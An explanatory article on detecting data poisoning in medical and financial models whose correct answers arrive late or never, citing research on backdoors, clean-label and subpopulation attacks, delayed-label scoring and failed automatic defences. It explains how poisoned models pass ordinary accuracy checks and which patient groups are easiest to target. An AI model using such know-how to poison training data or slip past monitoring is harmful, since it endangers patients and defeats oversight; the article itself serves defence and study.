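# Detecting subtle data poisoning when ground truth arrives late or never

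## How training data is poisoned and how models are normally checked

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A training algorithm derives a model's rules from examples, so a person who can tamper with the examples can tamper with the model. Engineers usually look for such damage, as for any other fault, by comparing the model's outputs with the right answers. In rare-disease diagnosis, lending, organ allocation and open-ended medical advice, the right answers may come late, for only some cases, or never.

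Programs that read chest X-rays are a good example because researchers have published on every stage of their development and use, including how someone might poison them.

### A chest X-ray reader from archive to clinic

Such a program begins with an archive. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) assembled 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. It used software to search the radiologists' existing reports for 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and mark each as present, absent or uncertain. Those marks are the labels, the answers on record for each case. The ground truth is the correct answer, here the actual state of the patient's chest. A label can differ from it because the radiologist erred or the software misread the report. Labels can also be inconclusive. The software marked pneumonia as uncertain more than three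 times as often as it marked it present.

The algorithm then trains a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers) by repeatedly feeding it images, measuring how far its output is from the labels, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It adjusts them in the same way whether a label is true or false.

Before anyone relies on the network, its makers test it on images that they kept out of training and labelled more carefully. Irvin and colleagues had three radiologists label 200 examinations for comparing versions of the model, and used the consensus of five radiologists on another 500 for the final test. A later buyer may want an outside test as well. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports one on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria,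 none of whose images had been used to develop the product. The test compared the product's output with CT scans, which show the chest in much more detail. It could include only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT scan, so it had no ground truth for other patients.

Monitoring begins once the hospital switches the program on. The textbook method is accuracy monitoring, which means tracking the error rate, or a related score, as labels come in. In practice, monitoring looks different. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Mayo Clinic team monitors the 17 imaging algorithms it has put into use. The team tracks how often each one runs, how often it crashes, whether the scanners and patients still resemble those in the development data, and what users complain about. This catches real faults, as when one algorithm's weekly run count fell to zero and the team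 traced the drop to a changed description for a type of scan, then repaired the routing. But a run count doesn't show whether an output was correct. The closest thing to ground truth in the Mayo system is the corrections that specialists make to the outlines some of the algorithms draw on scans.

Radiology departments elsewhere often do less. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes their monitoring as largely manual and reactive, and often dependent on ground-truth labels. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the usual audit looks for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, so it would be lost if a program issued reports with no radiologist involved. UK law currently forbids such reporting.

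### What the attacker is after

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to ruin the model for everyone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these availability attacks and observes that ordinary performance scores usually expose them, since the scores fall. In a small experiment reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) put random wrong labels on a fifth of a training set of handwritten digits, and the accuracy of a simple linear classifier dropped from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point, so the attack was hard to see but also did very little damage.

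Other attackers leave most cases alone. In a targeted attack, the poison makes the model err on a handful of chosen inputs, such as one person's scans. A subpopulation attack makes the model fail on a whole natural group, such as elderly women with a collapsed lung, even if their images contain nothing unusual. Surveys don't all classify attacks the same way. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) has only three categories, with no separate one for subpopulation attacks.

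A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In an X-ray, the trigger might be a few dark pixels. The attacker adds it to some training images and gives them all the same false label. Because the training algorithm exploits any pattern that predicts labels, the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. A practical difficulty specific to backdoors, NIST notes, is that the attacker must influence the data both during training and when the model is in use, because someone has to add the trigger to the image that the model is meant to misread.

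Poisoning does not require false labels, which a second reader can find. If an attacker files a collapsed lung as "no finding", for example, any radiologist who looks at the image again will object. "Clean-label" attacks avoid this by leaving every label correct and changing the images instead, so slightly that they still look like what the labels describe. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains one family of these attacks. The attacker alters an image so that the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the case the attacker wants misread. During training, the network learns to give the altered image's label to everything represented nearby, including the target case.

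According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but are the more realistic threat because attackers often control the examples and not the labelling. Makers of malware detectors already face this threat, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing service, and antivirus software then assigns the label. An intruder in a hospital who could alter stored images but not the radiologists' reports would be in the same position as those attackers. Experts could therefore recheck every label in the hospital's training set and find no errors, even though the set is poisoned.

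### Who could do it

*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) describes an insider with special access to the dataset who slips images into it before training and need not be involved after that. The paper suggests that the motive is money, since insurers, individual practitioners and companies seeking approval for a drug or device could all profit from a skewed diagnosis. It cites an estimate that fraud may account for 3 to 15 percent of the $3.3 trillion the United States spends on health care each year.

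An institution that contributes data is in nearly as good a position to poison it. Hospitals sometimes pool their records. In federated learning, each hospital instead keeps its own records, trains on them locally, and sends only the resulting changes to a shared model. Goldblum and colleagues observe that a participant has full control of its own data, labels and updates, though it holds only a small share of the total data. They also describe a conflict between privacy and security, because the cryptography that masks each participant's update also prevents the central server from inspecting it.

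Other attackers need no relationship with the victim. Developers of large models collect text and images from the open web, so an attacker can publish corrupted material and wait for it to be collected. Many organisations also don't train models from scratch themselves. Cinà and colleagues distinguish those that download a pretrained model and adapt it to their own task (fine-tuning) from those that outsource all of the training to another firm. In both cases, a supplier has access to the model before the organisation does.

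It is hard to establish how often poisoning happens. NIST considers it difficult to mount in the real world and lists a few documented cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter around the same time, and an attempt to mislead the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them after release, and none is medical. The list can include only attacks that somebody noticed, and the attack on Tay, which its users corrupted in under a day, was especially easy to notice. The health sector takes the threat seriously, at least in its written guidance. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) cites November 2025 guidance in which a coalition of more than 400 US healthcare organisations named model poisoning among the dangers to AI-enabled medical devices.

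The supplier's case differs from the others because a dishonest trainer can tamper with a model without poisoning its data. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, and an honest trainer unknowingly trains the model on them. A dishonest trainer can instead change the model's internal numbers, or the code that sets them. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), an overview from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists this as a separate attack called model poisoning, and NIST makes the same distinction. The results can look identical from outside, since *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that a backdoor can enter a model by either route. A search of the training set can find poisoned images, but even the best search will find nothing if the supplier tampered with the model and trained it on clean data, perhaps the dataset the hospital provided.

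### Counting errors

Two measures describe how a diagnostic program performs on ordinary patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the program detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears. The first two rows of the table below use the results of Basar and colleagues for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The number of false alarms is approximate because it comes from a rounded percentage. Nobody attacked the actual product, but the third row describes an invented backdoor that makes the program overlook pneumothorax whenever the image carries a trigger.

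| Images | Program reports pneumothorax | Program reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Pneumothorax absent | about 18 | about 901 | 919 |
| Pneumothorax present, trigger added (invented) | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Sensitivity is 19 out of 21, or 90%, and specificity is about 901 out of 919, or 98%. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because there are so few true cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 97%. Raising one measure also tends to lower the other. Nash and colleagues report that when developers raised sensitivity above 99% for programs meant to work unsupervised, specificity fell to between 28% and 67%.

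This program's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 98%. A program that reported "no pneumothorax" for every patient would be right 919 times out of 940, which is also 98%. This is a reason to ask for the sensitivity for each condition, even when nobody suspects an attack.

The third row shows the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *SoK* (2025) computes it for backdoors as activations divided by triggered inputs. In the invented row it is 20 out of 21, or 95%. The program misses about two such cases in 21 even without a trigger, so the attack does not account for the whole rate. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for a clean model.

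### Why a backdoored model passes

An ordinary test leaves the third row blank. The test images come from ordinary patients, and a tester who doesn't know about the attacker's secret trigger has no reason to add it. The first two rows can look exactly as they would for an unpoisoned model, as the attacker intends.

Nwadike and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They assumed a user who trusts any model that reaches a set score on an independent test. Their score was AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones; guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On clean images, the backdoored model scored 0.851 and the clean control 0.846. When the images carried the trigger, a small black square, the backdoored model predicted the attackers' chosen disease in 99.9% of cases where it was absent. The control's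 rate was also high, at 57%, but the gap widened to 99.8% against 27% when the researchers counted only predictions made with at least 90% confidence. These results may overstate the strength of a realistic attack, because 40% of the training images carried the trigger, far more than most attackers could plant. Khan and Abusaqer put the trigger in only 5% to 20% of their training images, which were much simpler pictures of digits. Their backdoor still worked at least 96.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images never changed by more than about one percentage point.

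Setting aside part of the collected data as a test set does not help either if the attacker tampered with the data before the split. The test set then contains triggered images with the attacker's labels, so the scoring counts the backdoor's answers as correct. An independent test set avoids this problem but still lacks the trigger. Targeted and subpopulation attacks need no trigger, so a test could in principle reveal them if it includes enough of the patients they affect. A group that makes up one patient in 200 contributes about five people to a test set of 940.

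Once the model is in use, a hospital that learned the true diagnosis for every image could see the errors on triggered ones, but the overall score can hide them if triggered images are rare. When Nwadike and colleagues included triggered images in a test at a rate of one in a thousand, the overall score stayed at 0.852. It fell to 0.761 when the rate was one in ten. Calculating such a score also requires the correct answer for every image immediately. Few hospitals have this, and lenders and transplant services often cannot have correct answers for every case, even in principle. Detecting an attack without those answers requires other evidence.

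## Ground truth that is late, noisy, selective or absent

A hospital, a lender and a transplant service can all lack correct answers for different reasons, and what each can do about it depends on the reason. A label is late if it has not arrived yet, and noisy if it may be wrong. Labels are selective when a decision, often the model's own, determined which cases got one. Ground truth is absent when neither waiting nor further tests could reveal it, because the event that would have settled the question never happened. These conditions can overlap, and as many as three may apply to the same patient.

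### Late labels

Verification latency is the time between a model's output and the arrival of the label that can confirm or refute it. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) measures it from when the input becomes available, which is equivalent if the model responds immediately. The survey treats labels that never arrive as having infinite latency. For monitoring, it is better to treat them as a separate case, because a hospital whose labels are only delayed can wait for them.

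The wait for ground truth depends on the field. A bank may need weeks to confirm that a disputed card payment was fraud, a loan can take months to default, and it may not be clear for years whether a cancer has come back. Screening also involves a long wait. Sweden's MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists, partly to find out how many cancers each method missed. This could not be measured on the day of the scans, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, in a trial of nearly 106,000 women.

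### Noisy labels

Label noise is the difference between recorded labels and the ground truth. It usually becomes apparent when a second reader disagrees with the first about the same case.

Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight expert pathologists to classify 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole, or something else. All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%). Early disease was much harder, with a unanimous vote on only 10 of the 73 lesions whose final label was "non-invasive melanoma". The panel also contradicted the hospital's original diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. Disagreement in a clinic may be somewhat lower, because the panel could not order the special stains that help with doubtful lesions.

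The panel reached no majority on 72 lesions, so its most experienced pathologist decided, labelling 37 of them invasive melanoma. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma in 28.9% of all lesions, the highest rate on the panel; the lowest was 18.8%. Nearly a fifth of the dataset's 199 invasive melanomas therefore got their label from one reader with an unusually low threshold for that diagnosis, and a single final label does not distinguish them from the 97 on which everyone agreed.

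### Selective labels

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bail as an example of selective labels. A judge sees every defendant's criminal record but learns who reoffends only among those released. Likewise, only approved borrowers can default. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies where the problem arose in hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

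In breast screening, only the few women recalled for further tests get a prompt label. In an interim analysis of the Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2.2% of women were recalled with AI support and 2.0% without. The other 98% had no further test that could have contradicted the reading. The number of labels also depends on the programme. Radiologists in a large German study recalled about 3.8% of women, nearly twice the Swedish rate, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Some missed cancers are later diagnosed between screening rounds, as interval cancers, but a missed cancer that causes no symptoms is recorded as a correct all-clear at least until the next round.

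Lenders approve the applicants who look safest, so the borrowers whose repayment they observe are not a fair sample of all applicants. If labels were missing at random, the remaining ones would be a fair sample, and accuracy estimates would only be less precise. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers systematically misstated a lending model's accuracy for all applicants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the dataset records everything the decision-maker knew. A common correction, for example, gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but a bank that never lends below a certain credit score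 has no labelled cases below that score to weight.

Datasets are also often incomplete. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who see information that the algorithm never receives. Two defendants with identical files may then differ in a way that explains why a judge released one and jailed the other. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tries to address this problem by using disagreements between decision-makers. If a lenient loan officer approves people whom a strict colleague would refuse, the outcomes of those loans give some evidence of whether the people the strict officer refused would have repaid. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong.

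### Absent ground truth

If a transplant service refuses a patient a liver, doctors will find out how that patient fares without one, but never how the patient would have fared with one. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the general problem that an outcome is observable under only one of the possible decisions.

Nobody will ever know whether a refused borrower's loan would have gone bad, so ground truth is absent for that applicant. But whether a model's labels as a whole are selective or absent depends on what the model predicts. A model that predicts survival after a transplant has selective labels, because they come only from patients who received one. A model that predicts how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without has no ground truth for anyone, since no patient both receives a transplant and goes without one. Researchers can estimate the average benefit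 for a group, for example by comparing similar patients, but they can't use that average to check the model's prediction for one person.

### Three hard cases

Expert consensus may not be ground truth. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of plasma cells in bone marrow, whose percentage helps doctors diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. Experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently. In Gitau's view, none of them is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. On this view, a model with 94% accuracy agrees with one panel's version of the standard 94% of the time.

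Diagnostic standards also change, so the same tissue can receive a different label years later. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era—And Beyond* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread 20-year-old samples without seeing the original diagnosis. They classified about a third of the lesions once called atypical moles as melanomas.

Consensus is close to ground truth about whether today's experts would call a lesion melanoma, but it is only a label for whether the lesion would spread, which has a correct answer whatever the panel thinks. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that current reporting guidance recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" when labels can be uncertain. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* discusses a more practical proposal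 by Adamson and Welch to sort lesions into those that all pathologists call benign, those that all call malignant, and those on which they disagree. The third category preserves information that a majority vote discards.

The second hard case is a cancer that grows so slowly it would never have caused harm. *Lost in digitization* attributes to Brodersen and colleagues the view that finding one is not a false positive, because the tissue meets the criteria for disease. On that view, a program that reports it is right about whether the patient has cancer, but this doesn't establish whether the patient was better off for knowing. Once a surgeon removes the tumour, no one can find that out, whereas if the patient and doctor decide to watch it, the answer comes late.

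In the MASAI trial, AI support raised the number of detected cancers by 29%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the extra cancers as a sign of benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This inference from tumour type is fairly weak, since a harmless cancer can also be small and confined to the breast.

Rare diseases, the third case, produce labels that are late, noisy and selective at once. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 Europeans who had a confirmed rare disease or a close relative with one. The average time from first symptoms to diagnosis was 4.7 years. Half of the diagnoses came within about nine months, but a quarter took more than five years. Most of the delay, 4.3 years on average, came after the first visit to a doctor, when a diagnostic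 program might be used.

Meanwhile, the record may be wrong. In the survey, 73% of respondents reported at least one misdiagnosis, which included having symptoms neglected or considered psychological by doctors. An evaluator who compared a model's answer with the record at that stage could mark a correct answer as an error. The right label may also depend on a doctor ordering a genetic test, and 23% of respondents said their doctors were reluctant or too poorly informed to order one. The survey excludes people who still had no diagnosis, so the true average wait is probably longer. A hospital that scores its model on confirmed cases has the same bias, because those cases are disproportionately the ones that were diagnosed quickly.

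### Scoring a model while labels are pending

The standard way to score a model on a stream of cases is test-then-train. The model predicts each new case, the evaluator scores the prediction against the label, and only then does the model train on the case. An average over the model's whole history reacts slowly to a new fault, so evaluators usually count only the last W cases (a sliding window) or gradually reduce the weight of older ones (fading).

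This works if labels come immediately or after a fixed number of cases. For delays that vary, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, describes storing cases in a buffer and scoring them in chunks once their labels arrive. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) uses a lagged error rate, which reflects predictions the model made before the labeling delay. With a two-year delay, a hospital would learn in December 2026 how its model performed in December 2024.

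Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, also try to score a model's present performance. They first define an "observation mask", a number for each case that is 1 if its label is available and 0 if not. The mask is the product of two factors. The first accounts for late labels and changes from 0 to 1 when the delay has passed. The second accounts for selective labels and is 1 only if the case ever receives a label.

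In these simulations, selective labelling distorted the estimated sensitivity far more than delay did. With an average delay of 25 cases and a memory of about 100 cases, delay alone moved the estimate by less than one percentage point. The researchers then simulated a lender that learns the outcome of every case the model approves but checks only 10% of those it flags. Sensitivity estimated from only the labelled cases was 43 percentage points too low.

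For example, suppose a model flags 80 of 100 frauds and approves the other 20. The lender eventually learns about all 20 approved frauds but checks only 8 of the 80 flagged ones. Based on the frauds the lender knows about, the model's sensitivity seems to be 8 out of 28, or 29%, when it is really 80%.

Prati and de Faria use the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels. If the model flags a payment and gives it a 70% chance of being fraud, the evaluator provisionally adds 0.7 of a correct detection and 0.3 of a false alarm to the running table. If the bank later finds that the payment was honest, the evaluator removes both fractions and adds one whole false alarm. If a case never gets a label, its fractions stay in the table until they leave the window or fade away.

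The estimate can be no better than those probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance turn out positive. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Gitau points out, so Prati and de Faria first adjust the probabilities using cases whose labels have arrived. The remaining error in the table is a weighted sum, over the unlabelled cases, of the difference between the true label and the provisional one. This error averages out to zero provided that the adjusted probabilities are calibrated and that, among cases with the same score and decision, the chance of having a label does not depend on the true label.

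Another test of the method used 284,807 real card payments, 0.173% of them fraudulent, and again simulated checks on 10% of flagged cases. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. The true F1 was 0.012, because the model flagged roughly a quarter of all payments. With unadjusted probabilities, the provisional estimate was 0.947. It was too high because the model had flagged every unchecked payment, so its probabilities agreed with its decisions, and the evaluator counted that agreement as evidence that the decisions were right. After adjustment, the estimate was 0.011, and the error in sensitivity was less than one point, compared with 47 points when only labelled cases counted.

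The adjustment does not always work this well. When the researchers added delays to the card data, the sensitivity estimate was 14 points too low. On a second dataset, of computer network attacks, the sensitivity estimate was correct but the specificity estimate was 7 points too low. In a simulation where every label eventually arrived but positive cases took longer to confirm, using the labelled cases alone gave almost the right sensitivity, while the provisional method overestimated it by about 5 points. Weighting each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked gave nearly exact sensitivity on both real datasets, but the researchers knew that chance only because they had simulated the checks.

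Prati and de Faria did not study attackers, but an attacker who poisons the model also influences its probabilities. Suppose a poisoned model gives a 1% chance of disease to patients whom the attacker wants it to miss. Until their labels arrive, each of them counts as 0.99 of a correct all-clear. Adjusting the probabilities may not help, because the adjustment treats all patients with the same probability alike. If 10,000 ordinary patients are given a 1% chance and 100 of them are ill, as expected, then adding 20 victims who are all ill raises the rate only to about 1.2%. Even this small discrepancy appears only if the victims' labels arrive. When the delay is longer than the window, no case in the window has a label, and the score is computed entirely from the model's own adjusted probabilities.

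### Windows with no true case

Even with prompt and perfect labels, a window may contain nobody with the disease. If a share p of patients have it, the chance that a window of W independent patients contains no cases is (1 − p)^W. For a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 patients and a window of 10,000, this is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Sensitivity is undefined in such a window because there are no true cases to detect.

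Another 37% of windows would contain only one true case, which is little better than none because sensitivity can then be only 0% or 100%. The hospital would need a window of about 30,000 patients to bring the chance of a window with no true cases below 5%. A clinic that tests 50 people a day would take 600 days to fill it.

Late labels make this worse, because the newest patients in the window don't have labels yet. If labels arrive 5,000 patients late, only half of the 10,000-patient window is usable, and the chance that it contains no confirmed case rises to 61%. If the hospital also follows up only a random half of its patients, the chance rises to 78%.

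The formula assumes that cases are independent, but infections and frauds come in clusters. Clustering leaves more windows empty for the same number of cases. Prati and de Faria found that more than a third of frauds in the card payments followed the previous one within a minute.

| Payments in the window | Windows without fraud, by the formula | Windows without fraud, in the data |
|---|---|---|
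| 200 | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| 500 | 42.1% | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 17.7% | 38.1% |

Monitoring software has to handle sensitivity scores that are undefined because a window contains no confirmed cases. Common libraries quietly replace an undefined score with 0, which can set off a false alarm. Replacing it with 1 makes an untested model look perfect. Provisional scoring can hide the problem, because the model gives almost every patient a small chance of disease, and these probabilities add up to "cases" even when everyone in the window is healthy. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting sensitivity only when the window contains at least one confirmed case.

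## Poisoning that leaves average accuracy unchanged

A poisoning attack is subtle if it greatly reduces accuracy on the cases the attacker has chosen and barely reduces it on the rest. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines two measurements of this. Let D be the clean training set, P the poison the attacker adds, and A the training algorithm, so that A(D) is the clean model and A(D ∪ P) the poisoned one. The filter F equals 1 for cases in the targeted group and 0 for all others. E is the average over new cases x with correct answers y, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

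Target damage = E[1(A(D ∪ P)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1]

Collateral damage = E[1(A(D ∪ P)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0]

Target damage is the poisoned model's error rate on the targeted group minus the clean model's, and collateral damage is the same difference for everyone else. Researchers can calculate these because they train both models and have all the correct labels, but a victim has only the poisoned model and often lacks the labels.

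If the targeted group makes up a share w of all cases, the overall error rate rises by w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage, where target damage is the increase in the error rate within the group and collateral damage is the increase outside it. Suppose the group includes one in 200 patients and the attack raises its error rate by 50 percentage points. Without collateral damage, overall accuracy falls by 0.25 percentage points.

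The definitions also cover backdoors. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) treats inputs that carry the trigger as a subpopulation the attacker constructed. Target damage is then the added error on triggered inputs, and collateral damage is the added error on ordinary ones.

### Poisoning one group

In the simplest subpopulation attack, the attacker gathers examples that resemble the target group, gives them all the same wrong label and gets them into the training set. The model then learns an exception to its general rule for that group. In the version Jagielski and colleagues tested, the attacker never sees the real training data, only similar data from elsewhere, and doesn't alter the inputs once the model is in use.

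The targeted groups were chosen in two ways. The first used recorded attributes. In census data, for example, poisoning reduced a model's accuracy at predicting income for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. The second, which usually did more damage, sorted examples into about 100 clusters according to how a neural network represents them internally, so that each group contained cases the network already treats as alike.

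The table gives results for clustered groups when the attacker added about one mislabelled example for each genuine example in the group. Added error is in percentage points, and each row uses the largest model tested on that dataset.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | Added error, worst group | Added error, average of five worst groups | Average collateral damage, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
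| Identify objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.3% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Tell men's faces from women's (UTKFace) | 96.3% | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Tell positive from negative film reviews (IMDB) | 91.3% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Predict income from census data (Adult) | 83.7% | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

The attacks needed little poison. According to the paper, 126 mislabelled photographs among 25,000 genuine ones raised error in the worst CIFAR-10 group by 74 percentage points. In the face dataset, 29 photographs among 7,000 genuine ones raised error by 50 points.

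These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. They describe the worst-hit of about 100 groups, chosen after the researchers had measured the damage, and the groups are small. If the face group was as common in the test set as in the training data, it contributed only about 25 test images, so chance could account for part of its 50 points. The simulated attacker also knew the architecture of the victim's network. When the researchers formed the clusters with a different network, the worst damage on CIFAR-10 fell from 74 points to about 16.

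Accuracy outside the group also fell. The face classifier originally misclassified 3.7% of images, so 2.9 points of collateral damage nearly doubled its error rate on everyone else. A developer with a clean copy of the model would notice the drop, but one with only the poisoned copy would see about 93% accuracy and might have no reason to expect better.

### A proof that some models cannot be defended

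Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no purely algorithmic defence can protect certain models. The theorem assumes that the data come from k non-overlapping groups and that the model gives every member of a group the same yes-or-no answer. It also assumes that the learner is "locally dependent", meaning its answer for a group depends only on the labels of training examples from that group. Such a learner makes the fewest errors by giving each group its majority label.

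The attacker picks the group with the fewest training examples and adds a copy of each one with the opposite label. The group's labels are now evenly split, whatever they were before. Nothing in the data shows which half is genuine, so the learner can do no better than random guessing on that group.

With n training examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k members, so n/k poisoned examples are always enough. Far fewer may be enough if the groups are unequal in size. In the paper's example of 1,000 training examples and five groups, this bound is 200. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability of more than 99%.

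As the paper points out, the proof covers only defences without human input. A carefully annotated validation set could break the tie, because somebody would have established which labels are true. But the defender would have to know which groups to include and get verified examples from the group under attack. For a rare disease or a population that a lender has always refused, those examples may be the hardest to get.

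### Which groups are exposed

Real models only partly fit the theorem's assumptions. Even when the attackers added two false examples for each genuine one, no group's accuracy fell to zero. Later work examined what makes a group vulnerable.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked thousands of groups in synthetic and census data, using only linear models. Group size did not predict how much poison an attack needed. The best predictor was whether some model could misclassify at least half the group and still fit the rest of the data well. If similar cases with correct labels surround the group, the attacker needs more poison to outweigh them. In one synthetic dataset where the two classes were easy to separate, the amount required ranged from about 5% to nearly 36% of the clean training set.

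Larger neural networks can fit more exceptions. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. With two false labels for each correct one in the targeted group, the largest models suffered 89%, 45% and 22% more target damage than the smallest on the three datasets. The gap was widest for 314 harmless comments mentioning Buddhists, where the attack added 2 points of error in the smallest language model and 82 in a larger one.

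The smallest groups, however, were hard to poison. Their average target damage was only 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs. A difference in how groups were defined may explain the apparent conflict with the 2020 result, in which 29 photographs did so much harm. Gupta and colleagues defined groups by human annotations such as hair colour or religion, whereas the 2020 groups were clusters in a network's own representation. A small group defined by human annotations may not form a cluster in that representation.

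A result from medical imaging supports this explanation. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers randomly relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. They were studying biased diagnosis, but an attacker's false labels would have the same effect. The relabelling did no statistically significant harm when a model could not easily tell the groups apart from the images (an AUROC below 0.9), because the mislabelled group could benefit from everyone else's correct labels. As the groups became easier to distinguish, the harm to the mislabelled group grew, while the other group was mostly unharmed. Patients whose disease looks different from everyone else's are therefore more exposed than patients whose group is only small.

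Researchers still use the method in new attacks. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on malicious code in machine-learning infrastructure, includes an attack that makes a model mistake green cars for birds but leaves its global accuracy intact.

### The defences that failed

Jagielski and colleagues tested several automatic defences, and none worked reliably. TRIM repeatedly fits a model and discards the training examples with the largest errors. SEVER discards examples that pull the model in unusual directions. The researchers gave both methods the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know.

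TRIM eliminated target damage in the worst-hit group of a small face classifier, reducing it from 48 points to −2, but in another group the damage rose from 24 points to 26. TRIM also made no difference to the smaller of two film-review models. SEVER's results were just as inconsistent.

TRIM can help the attacker. If poisoned examples outnumber the group's genuine ones, the model fits the poisoned examples, and the genuine ones then have the largest errors. In a demonstration with 20 genuine and 30 poisoned points in a group, TRIM wrongly identified the genuine points as poisoned.

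Two defences designed for backdoors look for unusual patterns in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Activation clustering found every poisoned face image but also discarded 25.7% of the training set, and target damage fell only from 22 points to 19. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poison, and target damage rose to 29 points. Finding the poison helps little if the defender must also discard a quarter of the data, particularly when that data includes the few genuine cases from the group.

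### Chest X-rays of children

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) carried out subpopulation attacks on a program that detects pneumonia. They used 26,684 chest X-rays and attacked one patient group at a time, with groups defined by sex, age or both. They changed between 5% and 100% of the group's pneumonia labels to "no finding" in the training and validation sets, but left the test sets unchanged.

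The attacks made the program miss more cases of pneumonia in every targeted group in the main results, which excluded patients over 80 because there were too few. Patients aged 20 and under were the most vulnerable age group. Some of the damage spread to similar patients, so an attack on people aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60.

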